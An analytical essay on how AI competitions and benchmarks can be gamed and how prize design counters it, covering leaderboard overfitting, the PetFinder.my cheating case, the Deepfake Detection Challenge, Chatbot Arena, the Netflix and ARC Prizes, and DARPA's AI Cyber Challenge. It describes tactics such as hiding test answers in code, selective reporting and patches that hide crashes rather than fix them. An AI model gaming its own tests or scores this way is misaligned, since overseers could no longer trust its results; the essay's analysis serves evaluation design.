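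In a third analysis, the gaps were often larger than a random split of the test set would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason for the mild result is that entrants who check the leaderboard only to see whether a new model is clearly better than the last are, in effect, voluntarily following the Ladder's rule. Entrants also know that the public score doesn't decide who wins. In a heart-disease competition that Qiu and colleagues use as an example, the winner chose models that did consistently well on both the public leaderboard and separate validation data.

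Overfitting is also often absent when software does the tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from it in about 60 percent of the automated searches for the best model settings that it studied.

The reassurance does not extend to small tests. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of the competitions with large gaps to non-random splits or very small test sets, one of which had only 90 public examples. Safety tests are often small because experts have to write and grade the questions. Suppose an entrant makes 50 filters that each truly refuse 82 percent of dangerous requests, and their test scores vary independently. The best of them will score about 86 percent on average on a test of 500 requests, but about 82.4 percent on a test of 50,000.

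The study also does not show what would happen if entrants attacked the leaderboard systematically. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable, but Kaggle limits submissions, and the random-answer attack needs hundreds of them to work well. An AI agent could make thousands if the organiser let it. A threshold prize based on the public score would also remove the main reason not to overfit, since overfitting would then win the money.

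Organisers can combine precautions. In a deepfake-detection competition, Hopf and Timofte (2026) gave entrants only 24 hours to process the unlabelled test material, then checked the top entries on a private test set.

### Creative work, routine work and cheap AI labour

A held-out test identifies entrants whose scores depend on particular test examples, but it doesn't show whether a good score came from original thinking or hours of routine adjustment. Qiu and colleagues call these creative and mechanistic effort. On a dataset of ship passengers, creative effort might mean extracting titles such as "Doctor" from names as a clue to age and social status, while mechanistic effort might mean trying hundreds of standard settings.

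In their model, an entrant's average score is

ν(*a*, θ) + ξ(*b*; γ)

where *a* is creative effort, *b* is mechanistic effort, θ is the entrant's ability and γ is the capability of AI tools. Ability makes creative effort more productive but does nothing for mechanistic effort. Better AI makes mechanistic effort more productive for everyone. Entrants pay for their total effort, and they value both the prize and the score itself, which can help their reputation.

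The effect of cheap AI labour is easy to calculate in one of the paper's examples. Each unit of creative effort adds θ points, each unit of mechanistic effort adds γ points, and total effort *e* costs *e*²/2. Even without a prize, an entrant puts all their effort into whichever kind adds more points, so the average score is the square of the larger of θ and γ.

| Entrant's ability, θ | Score when γ = 1 | Score when γ = 2 | Score when γ = 3 |
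|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9 |

When γ is 1, the scores rank the three entrants by ability. When γ is 2, they no longer separate the two weaker entrants. When γ is 3, all three rely on AI-assisted routine work, and their scores are higher than before but differ only by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove that in their general model, too, scores carry no information about ability above a certain level of AI capability.

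They say an entrant engages in performance manipulation if the contest leads them to put in more mechanistic effort, but no more creative effort, than they would have without prizes. In the model, only entrants of low ability do this. Performance manipulation differs somewhat from metric gaming, because routine work can produce a better system. If a company makes its chatbot safer by patiently applying well-known methods, a safety organiser should be glad to pay for it. The organiser should worry about routine work that improves results only on the test.

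To test the model, Qiu and colleagues used 28 Kaggle competitions from between 2010 and 2021 in which entrants predicted yes-or-no outcomes. They collected nearly 1,500 scripts that entrants had shared publicly. An AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, listed the techniques in each script and labelled them creative or mechanistic. The stronger GPT-4.1 then checked the techniques labelled creative and confirmed 63.2 percent of those labels. Where the two models differed, they used GPT-4.1's labels.

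The average script contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Kaggle rates some users as experts based on how popular their shared code is. Within the same competition, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than other entrants and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Their final scores were 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Among non-experts, each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher, and each additional mechanistic one with a score 0.05 points higher.

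These figures fit the model, but they are not strong evidence for it. Only about 3 percent of entries had public code, and people who share code may work differently from those who don't. Counting techniques also doesn't measure how long each one took. The two AI models disagreed on over a third of the creative labels, so the distinction between creative and routine work is unclear.

The competitions also predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. They show how people competed when AI assistance was limited, so we cannot use them to judge whether scores become uninformative when it is cheap. The dividing line may also have moved, since work that required an expert in 2015 may now take an AI agent a few minutes.

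### Whether steeper prizes discourage manipulation

The most important recommendation for a safety prize is to widen the gaps in reward between adjacent ranks. Qiu and colleagues prove that this leads every entrant to aim for at least as high a score as before and reduces the share who engage in manipulation. Routine work has diminishing returns, so an entrant who wants a much higher score eventually has to try something original.

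The result applies less widely than it may seem. In the table's example, routine work has constant returns, and entrants with ability below γ do only routine work whatever the prize. Even when the theorem applies, entrants who do both kinds of work may do more of each, so total routine work can rise.

"Steeper" here also requires that no prize gap between neighbouring ranks shrinks. If an organiser pays $80,000 for first place, $20,000 for second and nothing for third, moving the whole $100,000 to first place widens the gap between first and second but removes the gap between second and third. The theorem does not cover that change, which is the one an organiser with a fixed budget is most likely to consider.

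Contest theory also predicts that rank prizes encourage gambling. The two predictions are compatible because the models give entrants different choices. Entrants in Hvide's model choose how much their scores vary, while those in Qiu and colleagues' model choose only their average performance. A steep prize could therefore lead real entrants both to try original methods and to take more risks. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger on these data, because the study did not compare competitions with steeper and flatter prizes. The organiser of a safety competition who wants a large first prize should at least retest the leading entries on new material, so that a lucky result is less likely to win.

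### Hidden answers in the PetFinder.my contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption website, ran a Kaggle competition to predict how quickly animals would find homes. About 2,000 teams entered, and in April 2019 PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners". The first-place team, BestPetting, received $10,000 for a score of 0.912 out of 1.

The team had obtained the test answers, probably from Kaggle or PetFinder.my's own website, according to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. The team encoded the answers, hid them in its program and spread the decoding across functions with generic names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program used only some of the answers so that its score would be believable.

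Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, found the trick nine months after the competition closed. He had volunteered to help PetFinder.my build the winning models into its website, which meant reading the code closely. He calculated that the team would have scored about 0.43 without the stolen answers and finished around 100th.

In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the team for fraudulently obtaining the test data and concealing it. It also permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible, who lost his job at a software company. He apologised on the team's behalf and said he intended to return the prize money. He said he had cared about Kaggle's ranking points, not the money. PetFinder.my's founder accused the team of defrauding a contest meant to save animals' lives.

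Withholding the labels and using a separate final ranking did not help, because the team could apparently find the answers elsewhere. A final test on pets listed after the deadline would have exposed the cheating, since nobody could have stored those answers. Holding back the last payment until the model worked on the website would have protected that money.

Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make all winning code public. The rules already required winners to use an open-source licence, but that did not oblige them to publish anything. He called this a loophole that even organisers misunderstood.

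### Outside data in the Deepfake Detection Challenge

Publishing the winning code is harder to justify when the system is a defence. In December 2019, Facebook launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a $1 million competition to recognise videos in which AI had replaced one person's face with another's. The first prize was $500,000, and the winner had to release the algorithm. According to Fortune (2020), Facebook planned to borrow ideas from the winning algorithm but would not use the same software, partly because people could study the published version and learn to fool it. The organiser of a safety competition can avoid this problem by showing the code to independent reviewers instead of the public.

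All Faces Are Real, the provisional leader of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, lost first place because of the data it had used. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) quotes the competition's rule, which allowed outside data if it was free to all participants and entrants posted access to it on the competition forum before the deadline. The team had used a public collection of faces and another it had made from YouTube videos licensed for commercial use.

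Facebook and Kaggle examined the leading entries after the competition closed on 31 March 2020. By the team's account, the organisers accepted that it had followed the rule on outside data but said it had broken a separate rule about the documents winners must provide. They asked the team to provide permission from each person who appeared in the data. The team had no such permissions and no way to identify the people.

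Facebook announced the final results on 12 June and said that the top two teams in the provisional standings had used outside data that the rules did not allow. The team All Faces Are Real said it had not knowingly tried to get around any rule, and asked why Kaggle had never explained that the stricter requirement also applied to outside data. The team finished seventh in the final standings.

Other entrants had anticipated the problem. Selim Seferbekov, the eventual winner, had asked on the forum how the organisers would check outside data. Another question he asked, about YouTube videos, went unanswered for three months. Gábor Fodor, a highly ranked Kaggle competitor, said the decision undermined trust. The rules limited any compensation to $10.

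Requiring permission from people whose faces appear in training data is reasonable, but entrants needed to know about the requirement while they could still choose different data. The organiser of a safety competition should answer questions about its disqualification rules publicly before the deadline, and could offer to check data sources early.

### What the deepfake detectors could and could not detect

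The final test also showed how poorly the public leaderboard had predicted performance on unfamiliar videos. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test was 82.56 percent accurate. A different model won on the unseen test with 65.18 percent, and no entrant reached 70. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the second-placed team had ranked 37th.

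Leaderboard overfitting explains at most part of this gap. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains that the public test used only videos made with actors for the competition. The final test contained 10,000 clips, half made the same way and half collected from the internet. The winners did well on the new clips made for the competition and badly on those from the internet. The competition ranked them by log loss, where lower is better and answering "50 percent" for every clip gives 0.693.

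| Winning team | Public rank | Log loss on clips made for the contest | Log loss on internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

On internet clips, the winner was only slightly better than someone who answered "50 percent" every time, and NtechLab was worse. But NtechLab was the best of the five on clips made for the contest, so it would have won among them if the final test had contained only those clips. Facebook would then have learned much less about how the detectors worked on real videos. Roelofs and colleagues similarly suspected that differences between test data and real data may be a bigger problem than reusing the test.

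Even the final test was easier than real use, because half its clips were deepfakes. According to the dataset paper, deepfakes may make up fewer than one in a million videos in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine videos. About 99 percent of its warnings would be correct on the competition's test, but only about one in 11,000 would be correct if one video in a million were a deepfake.

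The organisers knew about this problem and reported a measure that gave false alarms more weight, but they ranked entrants by log loss because that measure was noisy and they needed only to compare entries. Log loss was a sensible way to choose a winner, though a good rank does not mean that a detector is ready to use. A safety prize could rank entries on a stable measure and also require the winner to keep false alarms below a set rate.

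### Selective reporting without prize money

A leaderboard can mislead even when nobody obtains the answers and there is no prize. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which AI companies value for the publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

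If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, it would be only about 8 points too high. A company can get an inflated score this way without tuning any version to the test, and readers cannot correct for it unless they know how many versions the company tried.

The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site stop companies from withdrawing scores and publish a limit on how many versions they can test privately. The organiser of a safety competition could go further by requiring entrants to register every version before testing it and by publishing all the results.

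## Paying for a fixed score in the Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize

The Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, paid for reaching a fixed score, whereas most Kaggle competitions pay entrants by order of finish. Netflix rented out DVDs by post at the time, and a program called Cinematch predicted how many stars, from one to five, each customer would give a film. The company offered $1 million for predictions 10 percent more accurate than Cinematch's, and it took nearly three years for a team to produce them.

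### How teams reached Netflix's 10 percent

Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers and asked entrants to predict another 2.8 million. It scored the predictions by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error in stars. About half the hidden ratings counted towards a public leaderboard, and the other half formed the held-out test that decided the prize. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9525 on the held-out test, and a winner needed an error at least 10% lower, which meant 0.8572 or less.

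Netflix also offered the leading team a $50,000 progress prize each year if it published its method. Researchers at AT&T, competing as BellKor, won the first in 2007 with an 8.43 percent improvement. The next year they joined an Austrian team, BigChaos, and reached 9.44 percent, a gain of only one percentage point.

Merging was the quickest way to gain the rest. Different methods make partly different mistakes, and some of these cancel when a team averages the predictions. If two methods each have an error of 0.87 and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.95, the average of their predictions has an error of 0.87 × √((1 + 0.95)/2), or about 0.859. Without any new idea about films, averaging turns two improvements of 8.7 percent into one of 9.8 percent.

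In June 2009, BellKor and BigChaos added a Canadian team, Pragmatic Theory, and passed 10 percent on the public leaderboard as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The rules then gave everyone else 30 days to do better, which turned the threshold prize into a rank prize. Many rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble and finished ahead on the public leaderboard, by 10.10 percent to 10.09. On the held-out test, both teams had an error of 0.8567. Ties went to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted about 20 minutes before The Ensemble, won the whole $1 million.

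### Why Netflix did not use the winning blend

Netflix never used the full winning system. In 2012, two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained that the company had tested some of the later methods and found that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Netflix had also moved into streaming, where it could see what people watched and when they stopped, so predicting star ratings mattered less than it had in 2006.

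Netflix used two of the 107 methods combined in BellKor's 2007 entry. Together, they had an error of about 0.88, an improvement of roughly 7.5 percent. Engineers had to adapt them to handle billions of ratings instead of 100 million and to take in new ratings as customers gave them.

Two methods that Netflix could run achieved three quarters of the target, and the remaining quarter came from a blend that it didn't want. The target measured accuracy but left out running costs, which Netflix also cared about, so entrants had an incentive to add another method for even a tiny gain. The predictions did become more accurate, so this was not metric gaming in the usual sense.

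The $1 million prize probably attracted the teams that produced the useful methods in the first year, and the publicity had value of its own, so it would be unfair to conclude that Netflix should have offered only the $50,000 prizes. But paying by the point, or capping the cost of running an entry, would have put less weight on the last fraction of a percent.

The contest also put customers' privacy at risk, which its scoring did not measure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some of the supposedly anonymous customers by comparing their ratings with public film reviews. A customer sued, and in 2010 Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

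### What the ARC Prize's rules are meant to prevent

The ARC Prize also set a fixed bar, but its rules limit what an entry may cost to run. It uses puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet first published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For instance, the largest shape might turn red while the others disappear. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

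Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, so the organiser knows that a perfect score is possible.

Starting in 2024, ARC Prize offered a grand prize to teams that solved 85 percent of the hidden puzzles. The grand prize was $700,000 in 2025. Under that year's rules, up to five teams that reached the required score would share the money, and the prize would carry over to the next year if none did.

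ARC-AGI-2 has public puzzles for practice and two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one semi-private and one private. The organiser uses the semi-private set for the live leaderboard and to test commercial models. Testing those models means sending the puzzles to AI companies' computers, so some could leak. Scores on the private set determine the prizes. The organiser reports each entrant's private score only once, after the contest closes, so entrants cannot overfit to that set.

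*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that an entry runs without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for at most 12 hours. The internet ban stops a program from sending the private puzzles to anyone or using commercial models that run on their owners' computers. The hardware limit makes it harder to buy a high score by trying an enormous number of possible rules. ARC Prize valued the computing power at about $50, or 21 cents for each of the 240 hidden puzzles, which is much less than the rules' efficiency target of $2.50 per puzzle.

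In 2025, the ARC Prize organiser began requiring entrants to publish their solution before learning their private score. Otherwise, a team that learned its method had done very well could decide that keeping it secret was worth more than the prize. Publication also lets outsiders look for cheating. In the PetFinder.my contest, nobody found the hidden answers until a rival read the winning code.

### The 2025 results inside and outside the limits

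In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, but the best fell far short of the score required for the grand prize, which went unclaimed. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won the $25,000 prize for the top score with 24.03 percent, at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle.

Private scores tended to be lower than earlier ones. A 2025 list of high scores on ARC Prize's website, apparently from the live leaderboard, includes three teams that later won prizes. On the private set, the ARChitects' score fell from 16.94 to 16.53 percent, MindsAI's from 15.42 to 12.64 and Guillermo Barbadillo's from 11.94 to 6.53. Luck could explain even the largest drop, because the test has only 120 puzzles. Luck also affects the grand prize, since a system that solves 82 percent of such puzzles on average would reach 85 percent on a set of 120 about one time in five.

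Commercial systems were already scoring much higher outside the contest's limits. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. Software from a company called Poetiq, which made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, scored 54 percent at about $30 per puzzle. That was a little over twice the score of NVARC's entry, at 150 times the cost.

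In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 passed the bar on the original version of the puzzles, scoring 87.5 percent on the semi-private set, but the run was expensive and used far more computing power than the contest allowed. Opus 4.5 was ineligible because it could not run offline, even though it cost less than $2.50 per puzzle.

### Overfitting to a type of puzzle

Chollet and colleagues doubt that the commercial scores reflect reasoning alone. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a prompt that contained grids of numbers and did not mention the benchmark or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. They conclude that the model's training data included a lot of material about these puzzles.

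A model can score well on hidden puzzles it has never seen if it has practised on enough similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this knowledge overfitting, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company could do it. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles will be unfamiliar to the model.

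A held-out test does not prevent this kind of overfitting, because the hidden puzzles come from the same family as the public ones. The colour code is good evidence that the model had learned the format, but it doesn't show how much this raised the score. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate. Entrants did something similar openly and within the rules. NVARC, for example, relied heavily on artificial training puzzles.

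Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the organiser wants. An organiser who only needs a puzzle solver should be satisfied with one that has practised. Chollet wants to measure how well a system learns something new, and practice undermines that measurement. The organiser of a safety prize usually has the same concern, because the dangerous situations that matter most may not resemble any in the test.

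### The games, milestones and paper prizes of 2026

For 2026, the organiser increased the total prize money to $2 million and added a competition on a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt.

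The scoring formula has several defences against gaming. For each completed level, it divides the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed by the number the AI system used, and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1 percent, so trying actions at random scores almost nothing. The formula limits the credit for beating humans, in case an agent uses a bug to finish a 20-action level in two. Later levels count for more, and an agent that completes only three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40 percent on that game.

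Only 25 games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. To counter knowledge overfitting, the ARC Prize Foundation made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics from the public ones. To show how little a public score means, it released a program that gets 100 percent on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players.

The official leaderboard excludes scores from the public games, because those games are easier and a system's designers may have studied them. It also excludes scores from any harness (the software around a model that manages its memory and tools) built specially for the benchmark. A harness from a Duke University team raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

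The organiser also introduced two milestone prizes, with deadlines in June and September, for the best open-source entries so far. They resemble Netflix's progress prizes and reduce the duplicated work that Delaney considers a drawback of prizes. ARC Prize awarded the first $37,500 to three entries and invited everyone else to copy and improve them. The research company Tufa Labs won that milestone and, despite publishing its entry early, later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The third-placed entrant said that scores on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well.

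Since 2024, the organiser has also given prizes for papers, which can reward an idea before it produces a high score. In 2025, judges gave up to five points for each of six qualities, including novelty, theory and how well the method would work on other problems, so accuracy accounted for only a sixth of the total. The winner received $50,000, twice as much as NVARC, for a tiny model with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It scored 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which no fixed score threshold would have rewarded. But the judges did not share their marks, so entrants could not check whether the criteria had been applied consistently.

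### The results of December 2026

The organiser announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 percent. The four shared a $150,000 bonus. Across ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, and the number of papers rose from 90 to 708. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

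Commercial models improved even faster on the new games. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best of them scored 0.5 percent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 7.78 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September OpenAI's newest model could complete nearly every semi-private game, usually in fewer actions than people needed.

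| Model | Date in 2026 | Score with the standard harness | Score with the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The last two columns differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The companies' own features preserve its hidden reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticized the official tests in July for leaving these features off.

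ARC Prize now publishes one score from a standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies, and another with the model's own memory features, which shows what the model can do with the tools its maker intended. A prize has to choose one of these scores, and if the bar were 85 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would both fail under the standard harness but pass with their own memory features.

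### When the field moves faster than the bar

Four teams beat the 85 percent bar on ARC-AGI-2, which had been far out of reach a year earlier. Much of the improvement seems to have come from better open models and careful engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that compressed an open 176-billion-parameter model to run on the permitted hardware. Agents then used the model to write and test small programs for each puzzle. The entry scored 87.22 percent on the live leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single idea. Tufa Labs credited its June milestone win partly to better base models.

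A prize for reaching a fixed score can therefore pay entrants for progress that other people made. An organiser could reduce this problem by measuring how much an entrant's additions improve the base model. The ARC Prize still got a published system that anyone can run offline on modest hardware, which the commercial companies had not provided. Unlike Netflix's rules, its limits on computing power ensured that the winners' methods were cheap to run.

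A required score can also stay out of reach for so long that entrants lose interest. ARC Prize dealt with this by dropping the requirement. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 was the puzzles' last year, so the top entry would receive $425,000 whatever its score, provided that it met conditions on openness and the type of solution. This guaranteed a winner, but ARC Prize gave up the right to keep its money if every entry was poor. That would be a bad trade-off for a safety prize, where the organiser may need to announce that nobody has solved the problem.

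Replacing a beaten benchmark keeps a contest difficult, but building the replacement can take a lot of work. For ARC-AGI-3, the organiser set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Six months after the launch, a commercial model had an almost perfect score on the semi-private games. The organiser plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention, in early 2027. Scores on the different versions are not comparable, so changes from one year to the next may be due more to the test than to the entrants.

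### What a safety prize can borrow

Separate test sets for feedback and for the final decision would work much the same way in a safety prize. Running entries offline would also keep dangerous test questions, such as requests for help with weapons, from reaching outsiders. If publishing a defence would help attackers, entrants could give their code to the organiser alone before learning their final score. This would still stop them from withdrawing a valuable method after a win.

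The ARC Prize's 85 percent threshold does not carry over to safety prizes. A system that solves 85 percent of difficult puzzles is impressive, and its failures do no harm. If a defence stops 85 percent of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 80 percent chance of getting through at least once. The ARC Prize also shows that a perfect score is possible by testing its puzzles on people, which the organiser of a safety prize usually cannot show.

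A capability test can reasonably use the harness in which a model does best, because the model's users will do the same. But a safety test has to count the worst realistic harness, because a careless company or a malicious user may choose it. If a chatbot refuses dangerous requests under one harness and answers them under another, its average score is little evidence that it is safe.

Once every leading system has beaten a capability benchmark, organisers can retire it, because it no longer shows which entrants are better. Safety tests remain useful after systems pass them, since a later model may fail a test that an earlier one passed. The organiser of a safety prize can add harder tests each year and still require every entrant to pass the old ones.

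## Scoring rules against gaming in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded software repairs and penalized wrong answers, because a bad repair wastes people's time and can do harm. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Entrants built AI systems to find and fix software security flaws without human help.

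### The task and the result

The software was open source, meaning anyone could read and reuse the code, and much of it supports critical services such as hospitals. The organisers planted most of the flaws in private copies of real programs. Entrants could also score by finding a flaw that nobody had planted.

Forty-two teams competed and seven reached the final in summer 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the seven systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws. Systems had 12 hours for challenges that required searching a whole program and six hours for those that required searching a recent change to one.

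Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million for first place. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million for second, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million for third. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws, though Zhang and colleagues later put that number at 25.

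### What each part of the score rewarded

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives this formula for the score on one challenge:

score = AM × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundles)

The accuracy multiplier (AM) was a number between 0 and 1 that fell as a team made more mistakes. A team's total was the sum of its scores on all the challenges.

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it encourages | How an entrant could still game it |
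|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 points per flaw | Proving that a flaw is real | Looking only for flaws that are easy to trigger |
| Repair | 6 points per patch | Fixing flaws without breaking the program | Stopping the crash and leaving its cause |
| Report assessment | 1 point per report | Telling real warnings from false ones | Giving the same answer every time |
| Bundles | 7 points per flaw | Knowing which patch fixes which flaw | Bundling patches that will probably fail |
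| Accuracy multiplier | – | Holding back bad submissions | Guessing when few points are at stake |

To score for discovering a flaw, a system had to submit a proof, an input that reliably makes the program crash. A patch, or change to the code, earned three times as many points as a proof. Trail of Bits had commented on an early draft of the rules, and its *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) explains that patching was weighted heavily to stop teams from concentrating on discovery alone. A system that only finds flaws gives the software's maintainers more work.

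Report assessment was the easiest part to game. During the final, the organisers sent out 13 automated warnings about possible flaws, eight of them right and five wrong. A system that marked every warning as right would have been correct on eight. Two teams that used AI models to judge all 13 were correct on nine and ten. An even split of right and wrong warnings would have made marking them all as right less rewarding, although only 13 points were available.

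Proofs, patches and assessments all lost value with time, from full points at the start to half at the deadline. The fraction that remained was

0.5 + (time left)/(2 × total time)

A perfect patch submitted halfway through a challenge therefore earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. This rewarded speed, but the penalty for taking time to check a patch was small. The team Shellphish ran each patched program on automatically generated inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch. In a 12-hour challenge, this delay lowered the score by about 0.02 points.

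A bundle was a claim that several submissions belonged together, such as a proof and the patch that fixes the same flaw. It was the only part of the score that could be negative. Suppose a system immediately submits and bundles a proof worth 2 points and a patch worth 6 if it works. If the patch works, the bundle adds half their combined value, or 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 points. If the patch fails, it scores nothing, and the bundle subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Ignoring the accuracy multiplier, bundling raises the expected score whenever the patch has more than a one-in-five chance of working.

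Pairing a good proof with a good patch for a different flaw could lose a team more points, up to 4 by the guide's formula. (Zhang and colleagues give a range of −7 to 7 for bundles.) Teams were careful, and 91 of the 99 bundles were correct. Seven of the eight wrong ones failed because the patch didn't work. The team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (Fuzzing Brain) lost a net 1.1 points on its bundles for Java programs.

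### How the accuracy multiplier worked

The multiplier depended on *r*, the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were accurate:

AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

| Share of accurate submissions, *r* | AM | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 0.9961 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.8704 | 13.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5904 | 41.0% |

Because of the fourth power, occasional mistakes barely lowered a team's score, but frequent ones lowered it a lot. Mistakes included proofs that caused no crash, patches that fixed nothing or duplicated another of the team's patches, and wrong assessments and bundles. A patch that was valid code but failed the program's ordinary tests counted as neither a success nor a mistake, because programmers routinely revise patches after such failures and the organisers did not want to punish that.

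DARPA wanted the multiplier to discourage brute force and the use of the scoring system as an "oracle", a source of hidden answers. The AI Cyber Challenge also revealed less than Kaggle's public leaderboard does. A system could learn whether its patch had passed the ordinary tests, but the organisers waited until after the deadline to check whether the patch fixed a flaw.

### Testing each patch against every team's proofs

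An entrant who finds one input that crashes a program can write a patch that blocks little besides that input. To prevent this, the organisers tested each patch against every known proof of the same flaw, including rival teams' proofs and the organisers' own. In the guide's example, three teams and the organisers have produced five proofs of one flaw, and a patch earns points only if it stops all five crashes.

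These proofs work like a held-out test that nobody can leak or study in advance, because most of them do not exist until the competition starts. They also require little work from the organisers, since rivals write them to earn points of their own. But how well they test a patch depends on rivals' interest in that particular flaw. If only one team finds a flaw, its patch is tested only against that team's own proofs and whatever the organisers prepared.

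Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could also lower rivals' accuracy by submitting proofs that defeated their patches. Extra proofs of the same flaw did not count as mistakes, so a team could have submitted dozens of variations to try to break a rival's patch. This would have been useful for exposing bad patches, because a patch that fails on a variation hasn't fixed the flaw. But all seven teams tried to filter out duplicates and submitted each distinct proof as soon as they had it.

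The teams may have ignored this tactic because, unlike breaking a rival's code on TopCoder, it earned no points and only lowered the rival's score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could have systems attack each other's patches. A safety prize could do the same by paying entrants for each rival defence they break.

### Disqualification rules and the "spirit of the competition"

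The scoring guide also listed nine kinds of conduct that could lead to disqualification. Four of them concerned ways to score without doing the work:

- **Hiding a flaw.** If a program crashes because it releases the same piece of memory twice, an entrant could delete every instruction that releases memory. The crash would stop, but the program would use more and more memory. The rules also banned patches that evade the tools used to detect crashes.
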